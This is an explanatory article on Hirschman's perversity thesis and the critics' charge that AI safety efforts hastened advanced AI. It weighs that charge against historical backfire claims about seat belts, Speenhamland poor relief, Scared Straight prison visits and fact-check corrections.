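# Hirschman's perversity thesis and the claim that AI safety efforts sped up AI

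## Hirschman's three arguments against reform, and the charge against AI safety

The perversity thesis is the claim that an action meant to improve something makes that same thing worse. The economist Albert Hirschman named the argument in a 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, and developed it in his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. He traced it through two centuries of opposition to political and social reform, along with the futility thesis, that reform changes nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, that reform endangers earlier gains.

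In the 2020s, critics have made a perversity argument about artificial intelligence. People who feared that advanced AI could do enormous harm tried to make it safer. The critics say these people instead made it arrive sooner, by founding companies to build it, making models easier to use and telling the world how powerful it would be. Some add that the rules these people propose would also backfire.

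### Three waves of reaction

Hirschman (1915–2012) grew up in Berlin and left Germany in 1933. He earned a doctorate in Trieste, served in the French army, helped refugees escape from occupied France and then served in the American army. After the war he worked at the US Federal Reserve Board on the reconstruction of Western Europe, and in 1952 he moved to Colombia as an economic adviser. He later held posts at Yale, Columbia, Harvard and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The political theorist John Dunn, reviewing the 1991 book in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991), thought that only a bigot could doubt that Hirschman was a partisan of progress.

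The project began in 1985, when the Ford Foundation assembled a panel to advise on American welfare policy. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf opened the panel by recalling a 1949 lecture by another sociologist, T. H. Marshall, on how citizenship had grown in the West. In Marshall's account, citizens gained civil rights such as free speech and equal justice in the eighteenth century, wider voting rights in the nineteenth, and a minimum of health, education and economic security in the twentieth.

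Hirschman thought this story too smooth, because each advance had provoked an ideological counterattack. Edmund Burke attacked the French Revolution and its Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1790, predicting that the promise of equal rights would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". As the vote spread in the nineteenth century, many writers disparaged the masses who were receiving it. One of them, Gustave Le Bon, warned in his 1895 bestseller on the psychology of crowds that democracies would pass law upon law to protect liberty and end up ruled by bureaucrats. Charles Murray attacked the welfare state in *Losing Ground* (1984), arguing that American programmes for the poor had produced more poor people. Hirschman wanted to know why such different opponents of such different reforms kept making the same few arguments.

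### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has applied Hirschman's scheme to present-day policy, quotes the book's definitions in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022). Under the perversity thesis, an attempt to improve some feature of society "only serves to exacerbate the condition one wishes to remedy". Hirschman's lecture gives the textbook example of a government that caps the price of bread so that people can afford it. Suppliers then divert flour to other products, and some bakers sell their bread on the black market, so the average price that people pay may go up. A policy is perverse in this sense only if it worsens what the reformers wanted to improve, not if it merely falls short of its goal or has unpleasant side effects.

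The futility thesis is the claim that an attempt at change will change nothing. In *A good faith examination of bad faith* (2022), the columnist Carlos Lozada gives the American example of the argument that the country already has so many guns that restricting them now would make little difference. People often call a measure "futile" when they mean that its effect would be small, and Sunstein warns against this. An anti-smoking measure that prevented 1,000 early deaths a year would not be futile, even though it would barely reduce the American total of about 480,000.

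The jeopardy thesis is the claim that a reform, even if it works, endangers something valuable already achieved. Many nineteenth-century opponents of giving more people the vote argued that democratic rule would threaten the personal liberties earlier generations had secured, above all the right to private property. Someone who argues this way can grant that a reform is desirable in itself and still oppose it because it would put too much at risk.

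Perversity and jeopardy are not always easy to tell apart. Dunn thought that Hirschman had misclassified Burke, whose main complaint, on Dunn's reading, was that rebuilding the whole French state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights, which is a jeopardy argument. Sunstein gives a general reason for the difficulty: if one describes a reform's goal broadly enough, any serious harm it causes begins to look like a defeat of the goal itself. If the aim of AI safety is "a good future", for example, almost any harm that safety advocates cause will count as perverse, whereas if the aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, only an increase in that danger will.

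### Why critics reach for perversity

Hirschman's explanation starts from the word "reaction". Eighteenth-century writers borrowed it from Newton's third law of motion and used it neutrally. It became an insult during the French Revolution, and Hirschman thought it stayed one because even many people who deplored the Revolution's excesses kept believing in progress. Opponents of reform have had to contend with that belief ever since. When the public approves of a goal, endorsing it, sincerely or not, and then arguing that the chosen means will produce its opposite works better than attacking the goal directly.

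The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is a good example, because hardly anyone now admits to having opposed its aims. The legal scholar Justin Driver examined what respected mainstream critics of the Act wrote, and reports in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia* that they consistently avoided challenging its aims directly and argued instead from perversity, futility and jeopardy.

Perversity has a further advantage over jeopardy. A critic who argues that a reform does too much damage to other things people value must weigh unlike things against each other, and the audience may weigh them differently. Arguing that the reform defeats itself requires no such comparison, because the reform would fail by the reformers' own standard. But Dunn observed that people who do not already want to believe this argument will accept it only when experience has given them strong reason to. Hirschman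 himself doubted that perverse effects occur nearly as often as people claim.

He also noticed that perversity and futility are hard to argue together. A critic who says that a movement achieved the reverse of its aim credits it with a great deal of influence, and so can't easily also say that it had none. For this reason, Hirschman wrote, different critics generally make the two arguments. Lozada doubts that people are so consistent, and gives the example of complaining that an anti-poverty programme will not reach the needy and will also destroy their will to work. Someone who dismisses AI safety advocates as a fringe that nobody listened to, and also blames them for setting off the race to build AI, has the same problem. Both claims could be true of different actions or different years, but the critic would have to specify which.

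People other than conservatives also use these arguments. In a footnote to the lecture, Hirschman wrote that groups out of power will generally use them, especially perversity and futility, against whatever the people in power are doing. Sunstein gives an example close to the AI case. In 2022 two behavioural scientists, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, criticised "nudges", the reminders, labels and default options that steer people's choices without restricting them. They wanted larger reforms, argued that nudges had drawn support away from these, and counted themselves among the researchers at fault. Sunstein replied that they had nothing like good evidence that this happens often.

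Late in the 1991 book Hirschman turned the same scrutiny on his own side and described three progressive counterparts:

- All good reforms support one another, so a new one can only strengthen those already in place.
- Disaster is imminent unless we act now.
- History is on our side, so resistance is pointless.

Hirschman thought these arguments were as open to abuse as the conservative ones, and he considered calling the book *The Rhetoric of Intransigence*. One of them is the claim of imminent disaster, which many AI safety advocates make in earnest. A claim isn't false just because it takes a familiar form, and this applies to claims of perversity too.

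### The charge against AI safety

AI safety covers research, advocacy and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and the term also refers to the people who do this work. They worry about harms ranging from criminal misuse to human extinction. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people in every kind of intellectual work.

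Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, while capabilities research is work on making them able to do more. The two overlap because a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful product, and much of the dispute is about that overlap. Acceleration, in this debate, means that a given level of AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have.

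Safety advocates have generally regarded acceleration as harmful because it leaves less time to solve alignment before AI systems become dangerous. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), capabilities were still improving exponentially early that year. More capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

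Nearly every account of the charge involves three companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the technology to the general public in late 2022. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, grew out of a London start-up that Google bought. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by researchers who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety. People who worried about the dangers of AI were involved in the early history of all three. By September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was describing executives and researchers who saw no safe way to slow down on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

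Hirschman wrote about reforms, and founding a company or publishing a training method is not a reform in the ordinary sense. The form of the argument is the same, though. The critic accepts the goal of avoiding disaster, at least for the sake of argument, and says that the people pursuing it have brought disaster closer. Four versions of the charge are in circulation:

- Companies: people who feared advanced AI inspired, funded or founded the companies that now race to build it.
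- Research: alignment researchers developed techniques that made AI models more capable and easier to sell.
- Warnings: by insisting that AI would soon be enormously powerful, safety advocates persuaded investors, engineers and governments to pursue it.
- Rules: safety regulation, or a pause in development, would make matters worse, for example by letting unused computing power pile up until it allowed a sudden jump in capability.

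The first three are mainly claims about the past, so historical evidence bears on them directly. The argument about rules is mostly a forecast. It is also the closest to Hirschman's original cases, because critics usually aim it at a policy a government has proposed or adopted.

The people who make these charges have little else in common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take the danger of superhuman AI seriously, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman had good reason to welcome that result. A hostile account in Salon (2024) juxtaposed the billions of dollars behind the leading AI companies with the belief, common among people it called "doomers", that AGI would by default kill everyone. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that AGI is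 near, considers the acceleration a bad outcome and blames hype for it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he wrote that people who claimed AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but only sped it up.

Other critics are much closer to the field. Ben Landau-Taylor argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that activists against AI had sped up its development in the past and were on course to do so again. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Landau-Taylor had long moved in the wider rationalist community, one of the circles in which the fear of AI took shape. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and has spent years among alignment researchers, made the same case about research at length in *What just happened?* (2026) and criticized his own past conduct as well.

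"Reactionary" therefore does not fit many of the people who make this charge. Hirschman used it for opponents of a reform who found it prudent to praise the reform's aims. Ngo shares the aims, and wants alignment researchers to hold one another accountable for how they have pursued those aims.

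## What counts as a perverse effect

An action has a perverse effect when it hinders its own aim more than it helps, compared with a baseline of what would have happened without the action. Anyone who claims that AI safety efforts backfired therefore has to name an aim and a baseline before arguing about the net effect.

Seat belts, an example from Hirschman's 1988 lecture, show how the sum works. Drivers who wear them may feel safer, pay less attention and cause some accidents they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would die on the roads without belts and belts prevent 400 of those deaths.

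- If careless driving adds 100 deaths, the total is 700. This is an offset: the drivers' reaction cancels a quarter of the benefit, but belts still save 300 lives.
- If careless driving adds 400 deaths, the total is 1,000 again. The offset is complete, and the futility thesis is correct.
- If careless driving adds 500 deaths, the total is 1,100, and the effect is perverse.

In all three cases some people die because a driver in a seat belt was careless, so finding such victims does not show that the effect was perverse.

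Hirschman thought that when a side effect works against a policy's aim, some of the benefit usually survives. Governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, he argued, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a measure that makes things worse. This argument is weaker for a one-time action that is hard to undo, such as founding a company.

### Failures that are not perverse

Britain made seat belts compulsory in the front seats of cars in January 1983, for a three-year trial. When Parliament debated whether to keep the law, the government claimed it was preventing at least 200 deaths a year. Ivan Lawrence, an MP who opposed the law, replied that the original promise had been 1,000, according to Hansard's *Seat Belts*, the official record of the debate. If the government's figure was right, the law had fallen well short of its promise but was still saving lives.

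Lawrence also objected to the loss of personal freedom. That loss is an unwelcome side effect, but no matter how large it is, it can't make the law perverse as a safety measure, because the law was not meant to increase freedom. A critic who thinks the lost freedom matters more than the lives saved is making a jeopardy argument.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument about AI in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She notes that many safety advocates have assumed that the fewer leading AI projects there are, the better, and that some wanted to require a licence to train the most advanced models. She accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but argues that avoiding catastrophe by massively concentrating power would not be success, because people would lose the freedom to experiment and adapt. That would be a grave loss, but it would be a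 perverse effect on the aim of preventing catastrophe only if concentrated power also made catastrophe more likely.

Opportunists sometimes capture a cause. A company might, for example, use the language of AI safety to raise money for a model it would have built anyway. In that case, safety advocacy has not caused the harm. But if investors would have refused to invest without the safety story, the extra money counts against the advocates and has to be weighed against whatever good they did.

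An effort can also help but be outweighed by other forces. Suppose traffic grows so much that road deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,100 in the years after a seat belt law. If 1,500 people would have died without the law, it saved 400 lives, even though comparing the two totals would suggest that it backfired. Similarly, the fact that AI has advanced quickly since people began to warn about it doesn't by itself show that the warnings sped it up.

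### What seat-belt laws did

Much of the research on whether safety measures make people careless goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman. He studied American rules from 1966 that required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. He found accidents became more frequent but less harmful, so the number of drivers who died did not change. This complete offset supported the futility thesis, not the perversity thesis.

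Peltzman later called the paper "a primitive piece of work", and said in an interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*) that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still holds that any safety rule will provoke some offsetting behaviour, and that the debate is about how much. Other economists soon found less of it than he had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the protection from the safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with richer data and found little or none.

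Better evidence came from laws that required people to wear seat belts. New York passed the first such law in the US in 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed at different times over the next eleven years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. The economists Cohen and Einav made this comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using data from 1983 to 1997.

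Their test for careless driving looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can't protect these people, so it can affect them only by changing how drivers behave. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises.

A simple comparison seemed to confirm this, because states with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. But people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so the danger may have caused the belt use. Cohen and Einav therefore followed each state over time and isolated the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. Deaths inside cars then fell as belt use rose, and there was no statistically significant effect on people outside them. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's estimate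 of 5,536.

One of their results did point the other way. In one version of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars rose by almost 9% when states let the police stop drivers merely for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav could not explain this, and the result disappeared in another version. Even if the increase is real, it only partly offsets the fall in deaths inside cars, which was about 6% in the same version. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year, so across the whole country these laws would mean roughly 2,100 fewer deaths inside cars and 440 more outside them. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, but fewer people would die overall.

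*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, under which the police could fine people only after stopping them for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. The main models again showed no effect on deaths outside cars, though a few alternative versions showed an increase.

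Researchers still dispute the size of the offset. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and police accident reports suggest belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations suggest about 10%. They acknowledge that these studies measure somewhat different things. The gap may come partly from careless driving, which a crash test can't detect, and partly from cautious people being more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective than they are.

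Riskier behavior may sometimes offset a safety measure completely. Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier work, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Safety changes in Formula One racing between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*.

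The British evidence is harder to interpret because the law took effect everywhere on the same day. The share of drivers and front-seat passengers wearing belts rose from at most 40% to about 95%. The government asked two statisticians, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent analysis, and they found that 23% fewer car drivers died or suffered serious injuries. Blakemore's *Trial Goes Full Circle* reported at the time that they found no significant change for rear passengers, pedestrians or cyclists.

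Lawrence preferred to count deaths alone. By his figures, deaths had risen by 27% among rear passengers, at least 14% among pedestrians and more than 40% among cyclists. He also noted that a campaign against drunk driving, with a new breath test, had begun at almost the same time, and asked whether it might account for all 200 of the lives saved. Hansard records that he drew on the work of John Adams of University College London, who concluded that the law had saved no lives overall and had only shifted danger from drivers to more vulnerable people. Adams later added in *Seat belts* that road deaths excluding motorcyclists had been falling before the law and did not drop below their 1983 level until 1991.

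Much of this is a disagreement about whether deaths would have kept falling without the law, and how many lives the breath test saved. The American studies are more convincing because other states show roughly what would have happened without a law. If Adams is right about total deaths, the British law was futile and unfair to pedestrians, but still not perverse.

### Speed and risk

A seat-belt law has an obvious aim, so it is easy to identify what the opposite effect would be. This is harder for AI safety, because people in the field have wanted different things.

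Some safety advocates wanted to delay AI, as Marcus says of the people he criticizes. Others wanted to lower the risk of disaster and cared when AI arrived only if the timing affected that risk. Toner says that critics often portray safety advocates as opposed to technology, but the ones she knows are enthusiastic early adopters. A third aim is for safety to advance faster than capability, so that people know how to control each new system by the time it arrives. This is close to what Toner calls "differential technological development", or building technologies that help people manage the problems other technologies create.

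Acceleration by definition defeats the aim of delay, but it defeats the other two aims only if it raises the risk. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI was only about speed. It could be true whether or not Yudkowsky had made a disaster more likely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without some action by safety advocates, a dangerous capability would have arrived in 2030, with a 20% chance of eventually leading to disaster. Because of the action, it arrives in 2028. The chance of disaster might then rise, fall or stay the same. The table shows which of Hirschman's arguments each result would support. It combines the second and third aims because people want safety to stay ahead of capability because they expect this to lower the risk.

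| Chance of disaster | The aim was delay | The aim was lower risk, or safety ahead of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 25% | Perversity | Perversity |
| Stays at 20% | Perversity | Futility |
| Falls from 20% to 15% | Perversity | Neither perversity nor futility: the action worked |

The jeopardy thesis could apply in the last row. A critic could accept that the risk of disaster had fallen but still argue that the earlier date endangered something else people already had, such as secure jobs, by giving them two fewer years to adjust.

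The table also depends on how one measures risk. The 20% is the chance that the capability *ever* leads to disaster. In the baseline, the chance that it does so before 2030 is zero, because the capability does not exist before then. Acceleration raises that chance above zero, even if the eventual chance falls to 15%.

Most people who want to delay AI want the extra time to solve alignment. A critic who shows that safety advocates brought AI forward by two years has shown that they reduced the time available for that work. To show that they also undermined their goal, the critic has to argue that those two years would have made the world safer. They might have, if researchers had used them well, but they might have made little difference if the important problems can be studied only on systems that do not exist yet.

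The 2030 date also needs an argument. If someone else would have built the same thing by 2028, the action did not speed anything up, and every entry in the "delay" column is wrong.

### Buying knowledge with time

The hardest case is an action that both speeds up AI and teaches people how to make it safe. Suppose a laboratory builds a more capable model to study how such models go wrong. Competitors copy it, and a dangerous capability arrives in 2028 instead of 2030. Suppose also that losing two years of preparation would, on its own, raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 26%.

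If what the researchers learn then lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, the risk ends at 17%. The acceleration has cancelled two thirds of the benefit, but this is only an offset, like the careless driving that adds 100 deaths. If what they learn lowers the risk by only 4 points, the risk ends at 22%, higher than it started, and the project was perverse for anyone who wanted to lower it. Someone who wanted only to delay AI would call the project perverse in both cases.

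The benefit also has to be measured against the baseline. Suppose the project did produce findings worth 9 points, but researchers working on older models would have made 5 points' worth of the same discoveries by 2030. The original 20% already takes those discoveries into account, so the laboratory can claim credit only for the other 4 points, and the chance of disaster ends at 22% after all. Even those 4 points count only if the people who build the dangerous system, who may be competitors, learn of the findings and use them.

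Nobody can observe these numbers directly. Cohen and Einav could compare states with and without a seat belt law, but nobody can compare our world with one in which the laboratory never built its model. The laboratory's critics and defenders could therefore agree that the capability came in 2028 and that the research was excellent, but still disagree about whether the risk ended up above or below 20%.

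## When a backfire claim outlives its evidence

People can go on believing a backfire claim for a long time when nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The claim that helping the poor creates more poverty is over two centuries old and has shaped important laws in England and the United States. Historians have since checked it against parish accounts, wage records and harvests.

### The Speenhamland story

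From about 1600, English law made every parish, the smallest unit of local government, responsible for its own poor. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, the gentry of Berkshire met at Speenhamland and set how much help a poor family should get. The amount rose with the price of bread and the size of the family, and a labourer could receive it while working. Some other parishes used similar "bread scales", and critics came to call all relief to people fit to work "Speenhamland".

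Critics described two ways this relief would backfire. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that people work because they fear hunger, and put off marriage because they can't yet support children. Relief, he thought, removed both motives, so the poor would work less, have more children and become poorer. Friedrich Engels and Karl Marx blamed employers instead. If a farmer pays a labourer eight shillings a week and the parish adds four, the farmer can cut the wage to seven, knowing that the parish will add five.

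A royal commission endorsed Malthus's version in 1834. Its members blamed relief for idleness, low wages, large families and illegitimate births. They sent out a questionnaire but barely analyzed the answers, and relied mainly on hundreds of stories from parish officials, most of them clergymen. Investigators rarely questioned anyone who received relief. Parliament passed the New Poor Law the same year, intending that people fit to work should get help only inside a workhouse.

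For more than a century most historians, including critics of capitalism, accepted that relief had impoverished the countryside. The best-known account is Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi thought relief had lowered wages because workers could not legally form unions. Even Hirschman took his history of Speenhamland from Polanyi. The economist Mark Blaug challenged the story in the 1960s, and many others later did the same. In *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, the sociologists Block and Somers (2003) reviewed this research and concluded that neither version of the story fits the historical record.

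Bread scales were much rarer than people had thought. Even in Berkshire, none of the 16 parishes in one sample used the Speenhamland scale at any time up to 1834. Spending on relief also did not feed on itself, though the commissioners had claimed it did. In more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, it rose when wheat became expensive and, in the early years, fell almost as soon as wheat became cheap again. If relief had made people dependent, spending should have stayed high.

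Farm workers did not become less productive either. By one estimate, the wheat harvest more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture grew by only about 8% between 1811 and 1831. On a standard index, farm wages rose from 53 in 1790 to 105 in 1812, fell to 72 by 1824 and rose to 79 by 1834. Prices fell between 1824 and 1834, so real wages rose more in that decade than the index shows.

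Rural poverty did get worse after the Napoleonic Wars, and spending on relief rose with it. Block and Somers argue that the poverty drove the spending, rather than the other way around. Wheat prices collapsed, 240 country banks stopped payments between 1814 and 1816, northern factories destroyed rural crafts, and threshing machines took over much of the winter's work. Parishes often spent two or three times as much on relief in winter as in spring or summer, as one would expect if people claimed it because they had no work.

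Block and Somers also blame the slump on the government's decision to restore the pound to its pre-war value in gold, and think the commissioners' story diverted attention from that mistake. This is harder to establish than the parish figures. Block had argued for a form of guaranteed income, so he had reason to welcome a history in which relief did no harm.

Relief may have had some of the effects that Malthus feared. The economist George Boyer, in *Malthus Was Right after All* (1989), found that allowances for children raised birth rates in south-eastern England. But relief also supplied about 8% of the income of low-wage farming families between 1821 and 1840. Relief would be perverse only if the extra births impoverished people by more than it helped them, and there is no sign of that in the wage and harvest figures.

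### From the workhouse to American welfare reform

The New Poor Law was so harsh that it discredited the argument behind it. Its workhouses separated families and made inmates wear special clothes. Benjamin Disraeli, a future prime minister, said in 1837 that the law announced to the world "that in England poverty is a crime". Hirschman thought this experience might explain why later British welfare laws met fairly little resistance. Americans too had largely abandoned the perversity thesis by the 1960s, according to *Economics Humanized*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a later book by Block and Somers.

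The claim about Speenhamland returned soon afterwards. Daniel Patrick Moynihan developed a plan for a guaranteed family income under President Nixon. Another White House aide, Martin Anderson, circulated extracts from Polanyi on Speenhamland, although Blaug's articles had been in print for several years. Nixon asked Moynihan to check the history, and the Senate eventually rejected the plan.

Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* made the argument famous again in 1984. Murray thought that benefits gave people on low wages a strong incentive to stop working, and that they then found it hard to start again. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noticed that conservatives had moved from calling federal programmes ineffective (Hirschman's futility thesis) to saying that the programmes hurt the people they were supposed to help (his perversity thesis).

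Whether Murray was right depends partly on how one measures poverty. In *Losing Ground Two Years Later*, Murray (1986) wanted the main measure to exclude all welfare income, as he had suggested in the book. He reasoned that the War on Poverty originally aimed to make working-age people independent. By that standard, a family that gives up work and lives on benefits counts as a failure even if it has more to eat than before. Excluding welfare income is a sensible way to measure independence. But if the goal is for poor families to have enough to live on, it leaves out the policy's main benefit, so it can't show that the policy did more harm than good.

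In 1996 Congress ended poor families' entitlement to federal assistance. The law had broad support in both parties, as *The End of Liberalism* (2009) notes. Block and Somers think Murray and writers like him did a great deal to bring it about, though their influence is hard to separate from everything else that made welfare unpopular.

### How the claim survived

In *From poverty to perversity*, Block and Somers (2005) compared the laws of 1834 and 1996 and asked why the same argument had won both times. They call the power of such ideas to shape economic institutions "ideational embeddedness", and they attribute this argument's strength to three features.

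- Malthus and his successors treated the labour market as part of nature. Joseph Townsend, who made much the same case in 1786, told of goats and dogs on a Pacific island whose numbers settled into balance with their food supply. If hunger governs people in the same way, relief should have the same effect in any century, whatever its rules.
- They looked for a hidden cause behind the visible ones, as Newton found gravity behind the falling apple. Lost jobs and falling prices could then count as mere appearances.
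- They told a story of conversion, in which people who had thought that the poor lacked money come to see that the real problem is how the poor behave.

Malthus published his argument in 1798, only three years after the Speenhamland decision. That was too early to observe its effects, so he deduced them from his theory. Someone who holds the theory this firmly can explain away almost any figures. If poverty rises under a generous system, they can say relief has corrupted the poor, and if it rises under a strict one, they can say the system isn't strict enough yet. According to Block and Somers, the story also lasted because the historians who refuted it disagreed about theory and never offered policymakers a simple story to replace it.

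This account fits Malthus better than it fits Murray. Murray described welfare dependency as "a state of mind as much as it is an economic plight" and considered every available measure of it weak, which makes claims about it hard to refute. But he also proposed interviewing 100 people who had depended on welfare in 1970 about the 16 years since, and said it made no difference whose theory the results supported. He also made a checkable prediction that new schemes requiring claimants to work would get enthusiastic press coverage and then turn out to have changed little.

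Block and Somers' use of evidence is not always better. According to UC Davis' *Sociologists Say Malthus Shapes Welfare Policy Today*, they found it unsurprising that American poverty was still rising after almost a decade of policies aimed at behaviour. But poverty might have risen even faster without those policies. They also pointed to the rising cost of housing and a minimum wage that Congress had not raised since 1997, either of which could have increased poverty regardless of the 1996 law.

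### Prison visits that increased crime

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began a programme to frighten teenagers away from crime. They shouted at visiting teenagers and told them stories of rape and murder, often exaggerated. A 1979 television documentary, *Scared Straight*, reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards. More than 30 other places copied the programme. The film had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

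Researchers have tested such visits properly. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine American trials from 1967 to 1992, with 946 young people in all. In eight of them the researchers reported assigning participants at random either to a prison visit or to a group that received nothing, and in the ninth they alternated. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened without the visit. The table shows the share who got into trouble again in five of the trials:

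| Trial | Participants | What researchers counted | Prison visit | No visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | New offence or broken probation | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | Contact with the police | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | New court case within six months | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | 160, in four groups | Official record of delinquency within six months | 36%, or 39% with counselling | 28% |
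| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | New offence within six months | 41% | 11% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a few results went the other way. In Texas, participants' own reports of their behaviour favoured the programme. The later follow-ups in Virginia also favoured it, but by then the researchers had lost track of more than 40% of the participants.

When Petrosino and colleagues combined the trials, they found more offending among the visitors however they did the analysis. They also repeated the analysis without two trials that had weaker methods, including the New Jersey one, whose own researcher doubted the random assignment. In the Cochrane Library's version of the review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, the odds of offending were still 1.68 times as high for visitors (95% confidence interval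 1.10 to 2.58). If 20% of teenagers would offend without a visit, about 30% would offend after one, with a plausible range from 22% to 39%.

This is a perverse effect in the strict sense, because the programmes aimed to reduce crime and participants committed more of it than the comparison group. Nobody knows why. *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary from the policy research unit MMUPERU, lists the mechanism among the gaps in the evidence, along with the age of the trials.

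Belief in a policy's benefits can outlive the evidence just as easily as belief that it backfires. These programmes continued despite the evidence against them. A 1999 sequel to the film again reported a success rate, 10 out of 12, without a comparison group. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes. A later television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the highest-rated programme in its channel's history. In the Illinois trial, the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys had all supported the visits.

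### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

Some backfire claims start with a real experiment but weaken when other researchers repeat it. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news stories containing misleading claims by politicians. In one, President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some students also read that American inspectors had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

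Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern among conservatives for a claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. But when they repeated the Iraq experiment with somewhat different wording, conservatives as a whole did not react this way. Liberals who read a correction about stem-cell research simply did not change their minds. The original evidence for a "backfire effect" was therefore mixed, but many journalists and researchers came to treat it as a general fact that people believe a false claim more strongly after being shown that they are wrong.

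Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 politically divisive issues, chosen because a backfire seemed most likely on them. They found no backfire on any issue. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

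Nyhan changed his mind about how much the effect could explain. He and Reifler ran new experiments with Wood and Porter, and in a 2021 article he wrote that later research and media coverage had exaggerated the original finding. He concluded that corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades, and that politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims. This gives fact-checkers a reason to repeat corrections, whereas the original claim seemed to be a reason to stop making them.

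### Why perverse effects may be rare

Hirschman had several reasons for thinking that perverse effects are less common than people claim. One is that actions often have welcome unintended consequences, which people pay less attention to because nobody has to fix them. Another is that some measures leave little room for the reactions critics fear. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to claim a disability benefit. He also expected most counteracting effects to cancel only part of a measure's benefit, as with seat belts. Devaluing a currency to improve the trade balance may cause inflation, which cancels part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

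Hirschman also suspected that the argument is flattering to make, because the person making it gets to be the only one who can see where things are heading. He pointed out that this is an odd use of the idea of unintended consequences. The idea began as a reason to think the future uncertain, but people who always expect the opposite of what a reformer intends are treating the future as predictable again.

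These are reasons to start sceptical, but Hirschman did not count how often policies backfire. His remaining reason, that governments can correct a policy step by step, does not always hold even for ordinary policies. Prison visits were cheap, easy to stop and run in dozens of places for decades, yet they continued. Most of the teenagers in the trials did not reoffend within the follow-up period, so the people running a programme would mostly have seen successes. Repeating a policy helps to correct it only if someone compares the results with a baseline and the people in charge act on the comparison.

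The founders of an AI company have much less opportunity to correct a mistake, because they can't repeat the attempt twenty times and keep the version that made the world safer. It may take years to find out whether the company has raised or lowered the risk of disaster, and by then competitors will have responded and its investors and employees will have strong reasons to continue. Even if it closed, others could still use what it had published. A catastrophe might also leave no chance to try again.

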